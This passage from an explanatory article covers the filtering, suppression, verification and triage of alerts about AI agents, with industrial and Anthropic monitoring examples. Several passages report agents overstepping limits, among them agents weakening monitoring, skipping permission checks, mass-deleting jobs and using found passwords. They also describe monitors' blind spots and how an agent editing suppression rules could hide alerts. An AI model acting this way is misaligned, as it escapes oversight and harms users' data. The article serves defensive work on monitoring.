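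Inhibition mutes alerts based on another alert instead of the clock. In Grafana's *Configure inhibition rules*, an active source alert stops notifications for target alerts with matching label values. If a server is down, for instance, people are notified about the server but not about each service on it. For agents, the source could be "model provider unavailable" and the targets "run stopped before finishing", with the provider's name as the label that must match. The muting ends when the source alert does, so nobody has to guess how long the outage will last.

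The matching is easy to get wrong. Alertmanager treats a missing label as an empty one, so if neither alert has a label naming the provider, they match, and one provider's outage mutes alerts about unfinished runs at all the others. A source alert can also get stuck firing, perhaps because the check on the provider has broken, and then it mutes its targets indefinitely. Grafana warns that careless inhibition rules can make problems harder to detect, and recommends silences or mute timings for most purposes.

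The targets should also include only alerts that the source explains. An outage explains alerts about unfinished runs. It may also lead an agent that has lost its usual tool to send a confidential file through a private email account, but a person still needs to review the alert about that.

A third mechanism, the minimum duration, holds an alert back until its condition has lasted for a set time. In Prometheus, the alert is "pending" during that time and fires only if the condition stays true at every check. With a minimum of ten minutes, an eight-minute outage at a provider produces no notification. This works for continuing conditions such as failed uploads or a growing backlog, but not for a single harmful act, which ends well before the ten minutes are up. It also misses intermittent faults. A single successful check restarts the count, so a connection that failed for nine minutes out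 of every ten would never raise an alert.

### Shelving and state-based suppression in industrial plants

Refineries and chemical plants have long had the same problem. Their main reference is ISA-18.2, an alarm management standard that the International Society of Automation first published in 2009. According to ISA, an alarm system's primary function is to notify operators of abnormal conditions or equipment malfunctions and support their response. A low-flow alarm on a pump that operators have deliberately switched off reports an expected condition that needs no response. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a vendor's guide to the standard, attributes alarms that stay on the display for more than 24 hours to broken or out-of-service equipment, ineffective corrective action, or alarm limits that depend on the plant's operating state.

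The standard distinguishes three kinds of suppression, mainly by who is responsible for them:

- Shelving is the operator's own decision. The alarm disappears for a limited time, and the control system then brings it back.
- Suppression by design is automatic. Engineers decide in advance that, for example, low flow doesn't matter while the pump is off, and the control system applies that rule whenever the plant is in that state.
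- An alarm is out of service when staff have disabled it under a formal procedure, usually for maintenance. It stays off until they put it back.

Suppression by design is probably the most useful of these for agents. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford, 2019) describes technical reports that accompany the standard, including one on how and when to use advanced alarm methods and another with examples for batch processes. A batch process, like an agent run, goes through a series of steps and then ends. A cleanup agent should delete files during its cleanup step but not while writing its report, so a rule could mute routine deletion alerts during cleanup and let them through during report writing. The software that runs the agent would have to supply the name of the current step, because the agent might report the wrong one.

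### A suppression written out

For the nightly test, the example company could write:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Mutes | Alerts about data access or destructive activity, from runs that carry the test software's label and started in the test environment, between 1:00 and 3:00 |
| Never mutes | Alerts in the top severity tier, which call for immediate notice |
| Owner | The head of the testing team, by name |
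| Expires | After 30 days, unless the owner renews it |
| Recording | Every alert in full, in a log that this rule cannot switch off |
| At 3:00 | Send the owner and the reviewer the number of muted alerts in each category, beside the average for the past 14 nights |

An alert has to meet every condition in the first row to be muted. If the test software fails to label a run, the alert goes to the reviewer, who spends eight minutes on it. If the rule instead muted everything except runs labelled as ordinary work, a missing label could hide a real fault.

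The owner is the person who has to explain the suppression rule if it hides something. A team's name is not enough, because the team may reorganise and leave nobody who remembers why the rule exists. The owner has to review the rule each month when it expires, but deciding whether to retire an alert permanently requires evidence of whether it ever led to action.

The count at the end is an easy way to check the rule and the monitor. If it is zero, then probably either the tests didn't run or the monitor has stopped working, and if it is 200, the rule is probably catching something new. But a nightly total that averages 61 will vary by about eight from chance alone, which is too much for the count to reveal one real fault.

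The alert about the copied customer list meets every condition in the rule. The run had the required label and started in the required place, and the alert was about data access, like many of the others. It wasn't in the top tier because the monitor couldn't detect that the customers were real. Narrowing the rule further would therefore help little. The company has to keep real logins out of the test environment, and somebody has to read a sample of the suppressed alerts.

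### When a suppression also stops the record

Anthropic ran a suppression for eleven months without recording what it suppressed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discloses that classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons had not protected its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges under that setting. Most of those people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

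When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

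About 95% of the flags therefore came from staff or known tests, and muting notifications for those would have been reasonable. Keeping the record would have taken almost no resources. The flags averaged fewer than four a day, and at the example company's pace one person could have read the 62 unexplained ones in about a working day. The original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer than Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic could search this late only because the raw transcripts still existed. A company that deletes transcripts after 30 days would have had almost nothing to search.

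The setting was also too broad. It was for internal use, but it covered people hired by outside vendors, and by Anthropic's account many of those vendors lacked the screening to keep out someone who wanted such weapons. It also seems to have had no expiry date to prompt a review. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, didn't consider the feedback platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it now thinks other undiscovered failures of this kind are more likely. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, given how long such mistakes last and how widely they apply.

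One remedy is to keep a record that the switch can't affect. The essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) suggests that a separate service could write a receipt, with the task's ID and the version of its settings, before each request goes through. Software could later compare the receipts with the monitor's records and report any gaps. The essay also recommends regularly feeding the monitor an input that should trigger it. This would have exposed Anthropic's problem quickly if somebody had sent the test input through the contractors' platform and not just the main product.

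### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

Suppressing the most serious alarms can be dangerous even if the system still records them. On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed eleven people. The rig's detectors could have set off the general alarm automatically. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, told a joint investigation by the US Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator that this function was "inhibited". The detectors still worked and their warnings still appeared on a panel, but the general alarm would sound only if someone on the bridge activated it. Williams testified that the rig's managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning.

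Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the arrangement by saying that the rig had hundreds of local alarms, many of which could go off for minor reasons, and that the crew could always sound the general alarm by hand. That is a fair argument against waking more than a hundred people for every faulty sensor. It is much weaker when several gas detectors go off at once, because the person at the panel has only minutes to interpret the warnings and decide whether to wake everyone. The general alarm could have stayed silent for a single detector and sounded automatically when two or more went off.

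An automatic alarm could have given other people on the rig some warning before the explosions, though it might not have saved the eleven who died, most of whom were working on or near the drill floor as the well blew out. The equivalent for agent alerts would be to mute single low-severity alerts during a test but notify someone immediately if several arrive from systems outside the test environment.

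### Who may change a suppression

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. Old instructions that people leave in place can also weaken monitoring. Mowshowitz recounts an incident from Anthropic's risk report in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The task involved starting other agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of legacy instructions, the new agents skipped permission checks and ran unmonitored. Anthropic found out when an agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company could not determine exactly what the agent had intended because logs were missing.

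An exemption from monitoring should therefore never pass from one run to the runs it starts. Agents also shouldn't be able to create, widen or extend a suppression, even indirectly. For example, Alertmanager keeps its inhibition rules in a configuration file, and a coding agent with permission to edit that file could mute a whole class of alerts in a change that looks like routine cleanup. An agent can draft a rule, but a person should approve it, and the file should be stored where agents can't edit it.

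Any attempt by an agent to change a suppression belongs in the top severity tier. Anthropic's internal monitors look for attempts by a model to make itself or other agents harder to observe, according to Mowshowitz, but the company admits that its setup still has some simple ways to turn monitoring off. Anthropic's models didn't mention these methods when asked to guess the most important weaknesses, which is reassuring only if they were answering as well as they could.

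The amount of human approval a suppression needs can depend on how long it lasts. A reviewer facing a flood of alerts needs to mute them immediately, so it makes sense to let the reviewer on duty do that alone for up to an hour, much as a plant operator shelves an alarm. A longer suppression should need approval from the named owner and a second person who doesn't benefit from having fewer alerts. The testing team shouldn't be the only one to approve a rule that hides the team's own mistakes. Anyone on the staff should be able to lift a suppression without approval, since the worst likely result is a night of extra alerts.

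## Checking alerts automatically before a person sees them

After grouping and suppression, the example company still has 157 items a day, but the reviewer can read only 60. The items are the three groups and 154 single alerts, of which 16 are real faults and 138 are false. The company therefore adds a verifier, which investigates each single alert and either passes it to the reviewer or closes it. The verifier passes 14 of the 16 real faults and 14 of the 138 false alerts. Including the three groups, the reviewer now has 31 items a day, which take a little over four hours to read.

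For the first time the reviewer can finish the queue, and they see 14 real faults a day instead of about six. But the verifier has closed the alerts for two real faults. In one, a user asked an agent to tidy up a shared folder, and the agent deleted a colleague's only copy of a draft. The verifier took the request as permission to delete the draft. In the other, an agent emailed a contract to the wrong customer. The verifier searched the mail log, which was running a few minutes late, found nothing and closed the alert.

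### Why two checks can beat one

The verifier is much better than the monitor, but using it on every run would cost too much. The monitor reads 5,000 runs a day and the verifier only 154, so for the same daily bill the verifier can spend about 32 times as much on each run.

Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the first check's recall and false-positive rate. Let $r_2$ be the share of the real faults reaching the second check that it passes on, and $f_2$ the share of the false alerts reaching it that it passes on. An alert gets to a person only if both checks flag the run, so the pair has

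$$\text{recall} = r_1 r_2 \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = f_1 f_2$$

A second check can only lower both recall and the false-positive rate. It is worth having when the false-positive rate falls much more. At the example company, $r_2$ is 87.5% and $f_2$ is about 10%, so the verifier removes about nine-tenths of the false alerts it receives, along with an eighth of the real ones.

Together, the two checks cost $c_1 + q c_2$ per run, where $c_1$ is the cost of the quick check, $c_2$ is the cost of the careful one, and $q$ is the share of runs the quick check flags. If the careful check costs 20 times as much as the quick one, and the quick one flags 10% of runs, the pair costs as much per run as three quick checks. Using the careful check on every run would cost as much as 20. A single check applied to every run on the pair's budget could cost only about a seventh as much as the careful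 check, and most of the money would go to checking runs that are obviously fine.

The first check should therefore err toward flagging, because a sound run it flags only gets a second look, while a fault it clears is never caught. But if it flags 80% of runs, the pair's cost rises to 17 units, which saves very little.

The formulas hold only if a team measures $r_2$ and $f_2$ on alerts that the first check has raised. A verifier that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary runs may well confirm 20% of the first check's false alerts, because different checks often make mistakes on the same runs.

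The same arrangement works for searching old records. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million stored transcripts for signs of internet access, a simple scan narrowed them to 9.2 million, so Claude had to review only about 2%.

### The two-stage classifier in Claude Code

The classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code is the best-documented two-stage check. According to Anthropic, file reads, searches and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to a first stage, where a model answers yes or no with a single token (a word or part of a word) and is instructed to err toward blocking. If the answer is yes, the model reads the same input again and reasons before answering. The two stages differ only in the final instruction, so the system can reuse nearly all of the input processing.

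Anthropic tested the classifier, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions:

| What the test measured | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, real "overeager" cases | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

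In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives $f_2$, the share of the first stage's false flags that the second stage let through, which was only about 5%. The second stage also cleared about 11% of the real overeager actions that the first stage had caught, and 4% of the synthetic leaks.

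If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the first stage alone would catch 9.3 of them on average and flag 849 harmless ones, a precision of about 1%. Both stages together would catch 8.3 and flag 40 harmless ones, raising precision to about 17%. A person would have 48 flags to read instead of 858, but the two stages would miss about one more dangerous action than the first stage alone.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the classifier could plausibly be missing anywhere between 9% and 30% of dangerous actions. Precision would change little across that range, staying between 15% and 19%. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs.) The set also includes only overeager actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, and the classifier probably does worse on those that nobody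 noticed.

Precision depends much more on the assumed number of dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous instead of ten, the two stages would have a precision of about 2%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. No change to the prompt has fixed this problem without making the classifier worse overall. The same weakness probably also explains the many misses in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

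These results don't transfer directly to an alert filter, because the classifier blocks actions and a verifier closes alerts. When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually has to retry once, but an alert that the verifier wrongly passes takes eight minutes of a person's time. The verifier has better evidence, though, because it can take several minutes and examine what the action did, while the classifier has to finish before the action runs.

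### Tests, queries and models as verifiers

For some alerts, a verifier can rerun a deterministic test, which always gives the same result on the same input. If an alert flags an agent's change for breaking the payment software, the verifier can run the payment tests on that version. It should use a copy of the tests from before the agent's run, in case the agent edited them. A failure confirms the fault, but a pass is weaker evidence because it rules out only the faults that the tests cover.

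A model can help set up such a test without deciding the outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) applies this idea to static analysis, in which software looks for bugs by examining code without running it. Confirming a warning requires finding one way to trigger the bug, but dismissing it requires showing that no way exists, which a model's explanation can't do. In the paper's system, EVIDENT, the model finds the relevant code and builds the setting for a precise analysis, and a conventional analyser then decides. On 200 warnings about Android drivers, EVIDENT removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the 160 false ones, depending on the model, and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. Systems in which the model made the final decision missed confirmed bugs with every model tested.

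Most agent alerts have no test to rerun, but many depend on a fact that software can look up. The verifier can check whether a database is in the list of test copies, whether a link is public or whether an email address belongs to a customer. Anthropic added such checks to Claude Code's classifier in 2026. The classifier now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public or private before an upload.

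The evidence that this helps comes from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it this extra context. On new attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the hardened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic made other changes at the same time, so the lookups don't account for all of the improvement.

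The example company runs the verifier only on single alerts and sends its three groups straight to the reviewer, so no lookup catches the deleted customer database in the largest group. Skipping the verifier for groups seemed reasonable when everyone thought each group had one harmless explanation.

A language model that reads the run is the most flexible verifier and often the only one that can judge whether the user agreed to something. For example, no database records whether "tidy up the folder" covered a colleague's draft. The model is also the least reliable verifier, so it makes sense to start with tests and lookups for the questions they can settle, then give the model their results.

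### Why a second model adds less than it seems

One obvious way to make a model's verdict safer is to ask another model. If one verifier wrongly closes 10% of real faults and another wrongly closes 5%, and an alert is closed only when both agree, then independent errors would lose just 0.5% of real faults. But models tend to fail on the same cases. The share that both lose is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

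where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for independent errors upward. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs of models that judge the same claims. They tested 15 models from five families and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in the models' answers. At that correlation the two verifiers would lose 2.1% of real faults, about four times the figure for independent errors. In the worst case, where the better verifier's errors are all shared, they would lose 5% and the second verifier would add nothing.

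Teams often choose the second model from a different company to avoid this, but Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered more, so choosing a more accurate second model usually helps more than choosing one from a different company.

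However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they have different makers and designs. The study compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

Adding more voters doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is roughly

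$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average of 0.39, this comes to 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel, by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

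When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right almost always. That is worrying for someone deciding whether to close an alert. The exact figures won't carry over to alerts, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and several of the models are now old. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern, with a majority vote of 15 models scoring 84.3% and the best single model scoring 90.5%.

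On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of those 15 models was right. This suggests passing an alert if any model classifies it as real. Recall would go up, but the reviewer would also get every false alert that any one model misclassified. For the same money, a team will probably get more from a verifier that uses different evidence, such as a database lookup, because its errors have little to do with how a model processes text.

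### What the verifier should read

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent can produce a convincing reason for a bad action, such as that the user implicitly approved it earlier. It withholds tool output because hostile instructions usually enter there, for example in a web page that tells the agent to send out its passwords. Even without the page, the classifier can detect that sending passwords to an outside address isn't what the user asked for.

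In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest when it saw only commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic chose a middle course, but if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

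When one agent gives a task to another, the instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's run, so any action it describes looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when an agent hands over a task and again when the results come back.

Anthropic's offline monitors for its own staff's agents, by contrast, do read the agent's reasoning. The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and the agent's opinion is poor evidence of that. The offline monitors also look for harmful intentions, which may appear in the reasoning even when every command looks innocent. Most alert filters more often have to decide whether an action was authorised, so leaving out the agent's explanations is probably the better default.

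Tool output is harder for a verifier to handle because it often contains the only record of what happened. At the example company, an agent's report that it deleted "test_db_4" is not good evidence that the database was a test copy. The verifier should make its own query where it can, and treat text from the run as unverified.

Long runs are also harder to check. In tests described in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, one of the offline monitors read 20 difficult transcripts three times each. It caught 87% when the transcripts were unchanged, 63% after the testers added 200,000 tokens of harmless material at the start, and 32% after they added another 200,000 at the end. This monitor normally reads a run several times as it grows, so the last test was harder than normal use. Checking an alert is easier if the verifier gets the flagged action, the user's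 request and the steps just before and after the action.

It is less clear whether the verifier should see why the monitor raised the alert. Seeing the reason saves time, but the verifier may defer to it. In Claude Code, the second stage gets the same input as the first and apparently doesn't see the first stage's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that most evaluations of models that sort code warnings measure only the end result and don't separate how the model treats correct and wrong evidence. A team can test whether its verifier defers to the monitor's reason by attaching wrong reasons to some alerts and counting how often the verdict changes.

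### Trials on security alerts and code warnings

Few published trials cover alerts about AI agents, but several cover alerts in computer security. In the table, a "real" alert is one about an attack or a bug.

| Trial | Real / false alerts | False alerts removed | Real alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alerts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 / 50 | 92% | 0 |
| Network alerts, GPT-5 | 5 / 30 | 100% | 1 of 5 |
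| Company-wide alerts, five common agent designs | 225 / 1,022 | at least 89% | 40.4–70.2% |
| Company-wide alerts, AIDA | 225 / 1,022 | about 99% | 3.1% |
| Code warnings, EVIDENT | 40 / 160 | 48.8–63.8% | 0 |

The results in the first two rows look excellent, but *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave its models evidence that somebody had already selected, and five attacks, one of them missed, are too few to estimate the real miss rate reliably. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues gave their agents only the alert and access to the company's logs, so the agents had to decide what to search for. All five common designs missed at least two in five attack alerts. The trials used different models and data, so they don't isolate the effect of searching, but having to search probably explains a good part of the gap.

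In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 433 code warnings from Tencent's advertising software, of which 328 were false. The best approach combined an LLM with static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings. Du and colleagues describe its recall as high, but even 90% recall would wrongly dismiss ten or eleven of the 105 real bugs.

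The methods took between 2 and 110 seconds per warning and cost at most $0.12, while a developer needs 10 to 20 minutes. At $0.12 each, verifying the example company's 154 alerts would cost about $18 a day. Agent runs can be much longer than the code around a warning, so the actual cost might be several times higher, but still far less than paying a second reviewer. When Tencent's developers dismiss a warning as false, a second person checks the decision. A team that replaces the developers with a model should be cautious about dropping this second check.

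### When the verifier is unsure

Wrongly closing an alert is usually worse than wrongly passing one to an analyst, because nobody looks at a closed alert again. Tsegai and colleagues found that their agents did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert. The agents made about as many searches before closing an alert as before passing it on, and four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before closing.

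Empty searches were especially dangerous because four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches returned nothing. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name, chose the wrong hour, or looked before the log was complete, as the example company's verifier did. A verifier should have to show that a search could have found the evidence, for instance by first finding a similar event that is known to have happened.

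Asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, the model reviewed its own decisions, correcting 16 wrong ones but changing 79 correct ones to wrong. In another, it wrote its own checking questions, correcting 25 decisions but changing 132 correct ones to wrong. According to Tsegai and colleagues, these reviews often reinterpreted the evidence the agent already had instead of adding new evidence.

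Their own system, AIDA, splits the work among four agents. The first plans which evidence to look for, and the second runs the searches and adds the results to a record that later steps can't overwrite. The first agent then proposes a decision. The third, which doesn't share the first one's context, challenges the proposal, and the fourth makes the final decision. The fourth requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst, and can order another round of searches. AIDA passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the common designs, and missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. The fourth agent corrected 31 wrong proposals and didn't reverse any correct ones.

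The test was easier than it looks, though, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests, and neither rule produced a harmless alert in the sample. A fixed instruction to pass only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Only two alerts concerned an attacker gaining higher privileges, too few to show how AIDA handles the more serious stages of an attack. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying how the other systems failed on the same alerts. Their diagnosis of those failures is probably more useful than AIDA's score.

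In practice, the reviewer's time limits how many alerts the verifier can pass on, so the verifier should rank its doubtful cases and pass on enough to fill that time. The example company uses only 31 of its 60 places, so the reviewer could also read some of the closures the verifier was least sure about. In principle, the verifier should close an alert only if the chance that it is real, times the damage from missing it, is less than the effort of reading it. If a missed fault takes 40 hours to repair on average and an alert takes eight minutes to read, the verifier should pass on anything with more than a 0.3% chance of being real. Hardly any alert would have a lower chance than that, so the queue would overflow again.

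The verifier also needs to be able to return "uncertain", with a note of what it checked, so the reviewer can continue from there. If the verifier crashes or times out, the alert should go to the reviewer.

### Fifty runs a week at Anthropic

Anthropic filters alerts about the agents its own staff use in a similar way. According to its April 2026 risk report, a second stage drops 95% of what one of the offline monitors flags. A summarising tool then picks out the most concerning actions, and researchers read roughly 50 runs a week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's later report on the security blog ai.rud.is, still puts the figure at about 50.

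That is a manageable number, but there is little evidence of what the filter misses. Anthropic mixed five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise into one day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. With a sample that small, the true recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The company didn't run this test on the second stage of its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring recall again. Sampling reduces recall further, since the monitors cover only 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic that involve tools.

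In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both and the second surfaced neither, probably because Anthropic had built the second stage to concentrate on the paths to catastrophe in its risk report, which don't include accidental mass deletion. Anthropic says it would have liked to see both cases. A better model wouldn't have fixed this, because the verifier checked for a narrower set of problems than the reviewers cared about. Keeping a few dozen known real alerts of different kinds, and running them through the verifier whenever its instructions change, would catch this sort of gap with fairly little effort.

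## Sorting alerts by severity and by what can be done

The example company's reviewer can now finish the day's 31 items, but some are too urgent to wait in the queue. If an agent is still copying customer records to an outside server and its alert is thirtieth in the queue, the reviewer won't open it for almost four hours, and by then the copying will probably have finished. The company has to decide which items come first, which can wait and which justify waking somebody up.

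Many tools offer a single "priority" field for this, with values such as high, medium and low. That one label often mixes up how bad the harm is, how likely the alert is to be true, how soon action stops helping, and whether anyone can do anything. The answers can point in different directions:

| Alert | Harm | Chance it is true | Time left to act | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is copying customer records to an outside server | Severe | 70% | Minutes | Cut the connection |
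| Agent erased the only copy of a research survey | Severe | 95% | None | Nothing restores the data |
| Agent left a test server running | A few dollars a day | 95% | Weeks | Switch it off |
| Agent may have changed how invoices are rounded | Large if true | 10% | Until invoices go out on Friday | Check one file |

A team that sorts by harm alone would wake someone at night for the lost survey, even though that person could do nothing about it. Somebody still has to tell the survey's owner and remove the agent's permission to delete such files, but both can wait for working hours as long as the agent has stopped. The test server is a mild problem with an easy fix that requires no judgement, so software can switch the server off and add a line to a weekly list.

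Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* suggests that engineers ask three questions before they let an alert page (urgently message) the person on call: whether that person can act, whether the action could wait until morning and whether software could safely do it instead.

Some failures happen too fast for a person's response to help. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives the example of a service that is allowed to fail for only 0.001% of a month. A total outage uses up that allowance in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems would notice it. Google recommends designing the service so that total outages are very unlikely. For example, if each change goes to 1% of users first, a change that breaks the service for them takes 43 minutes to use up the allowance. An agent can delete a database in less than 26 seconds. An alert may help people recover the data, but only limits on the agent's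 permissions can prevent the deletion.

### When an alert is worth a person's time

A simple rule combines all four considerations. Escalate an alert, meaning pass it to a person, when

$$p \times A > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the alert is real, $A$ is the avoidable loss and $c$ is the cost of reviewing it. The avoidable loss is the loss if nobody acts minus the loss if somebody does, so it depends on how bad the harm is, how much time is left and what anyone can do.

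Suppose the verifier estimates a 40% chance that an agent has put a confidential price list on a public web page. The harm from a leak, measured in hours of staff time, would be 5 hours if someone takes the page down within ten minutes, 35 if they do it at the end of the day, and 65 if it stays up for a week. Acting within ten minutes rather than after a week would avoid 60 hours of harm if the leak is real, or 24 on average given the 40% chance, and a review takes eight minutes.

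The same numbers help to choose the tier. Waiting until the end of the day adds 30 hours of loss if the problem is real, or 12 hours on average after accounting for the chance that it isn't. If interrupting someone takes an hour more of their time than letting them read the alert later, the alert should go out immediately. This holds for any probability above about 3%, so the verifier's estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. For the lost survey, $p$ is close to 1 and the loss may be hundreds of hours, but none of it is avoidable, so interrupting someone wouldn't reduce it.

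The rule is less useful when reviewers are short of time, because nearly every alert passes it, as with the verifier. When the queue is full, reading one alert means leaving another unread, so the real cost of a review is the expected loss from the alert it displaces. A team can rank its alerts by $p \times A$ and read from the top until time runs out. If the unread alerts still have a high expected loss, the team has a good argument for hiring another reviewer.

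### Four existing schemes

Few published schemes use all four considerations. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the severity levels of MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, to AI agents. *Tenets of SRE* (Treynor Sloss, 2017) describes the categories used in site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping its services running. CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, published SSVC, a decision tree for software vulnerabilities. *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives a scheme for agents' actions.

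| Scheme | Categories | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic, critical, marginal, negligible | How bad the consequence is |
| Site reliability engineering | Alert, ticket, log | Whether a person must act, and how soon |
| SSVC | Act, Attend, Track*, Track | Whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much depends on the system |
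| AWS | Approve, notify, autonomous | The impact of an action and whether anyone can reverse it |

In Boston and colleagues' version of the military scale, a catastrophic failure stops automated processing. A person must review a critical failure before anyone relies on the result, a marginal one goes into periodic samples, and software handles a negligible one. The levels are easy to understand, but the response depends only on the harm, so the lost survey would rank as high as the copying that someone could still stop.

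Google bases its categories on the response required. For Treynor Sloss, an alert means that a person must act immediately, and a ticket means that they can act within a few days and no damage will result. People read logs only when something else gives them a reason to.

Google chooses between a page and a ticket by how fast a service is using up its error budget, the amount of failure allowed in a month. Using 2% of the budget in an hour triggers a page, while using 10% over three days creates a ticket. The slower problem uses five times as much of the budget, but it can wait until the next working day. This split is probably the best starting point for agent alerts, though it assumes that the alert is true.

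Only four of the 36 combinations of answers in CISA's tree lead to "Act", the top category, which calls for a fix as soon as possible. All four require evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, which keeps the category small. Whether a fix is available doesn't affect the category. That makes sense for software flaws, because an organisation can often disconnect a vulnerable system while it waits for a patch, but agent alerts more often concern harm that is already complete.

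The tree also has no "unknown" option. If CISA lacks an answer, it makes the most reasonable assumption based on past events. A company with new agents has few past events to draw on, so it is safer to look up any missing fact that could put an alert in the top tier, and to assume the worse answer if the lookup fails.

CISA (2026) has since ordered US federal agencies to follow a new scheme that replaces priority words with deadlines. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the scheme as a table. The answers to four questions, each with two options, determine whether a fix is due within 3, 14 or 60 days, or at the next major upgrade. In three of the 16 combinations, the agency must also investigate whether an attacker has already got in. People are less likely to disagree about what "3 days" means than about what "high" means. A similar investigation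 is also a good idea for AI agents, because if one run leaked a file, earlier runs may have done the same unnoticed.

AWS's classes apply to actions before they happen. An agent can take an "autonomous" action freely and a "notify" action as long as an operator knows about it, but it must wait for a person before taking an "approve" action. If permanent deletion requires approval, the company may never get an alert about a lost survey. If an agent still takes an "approve" action without approval, software can detect this without a model's judgement and should send an alert immediately.

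### An auditing agent with 10,453 findings

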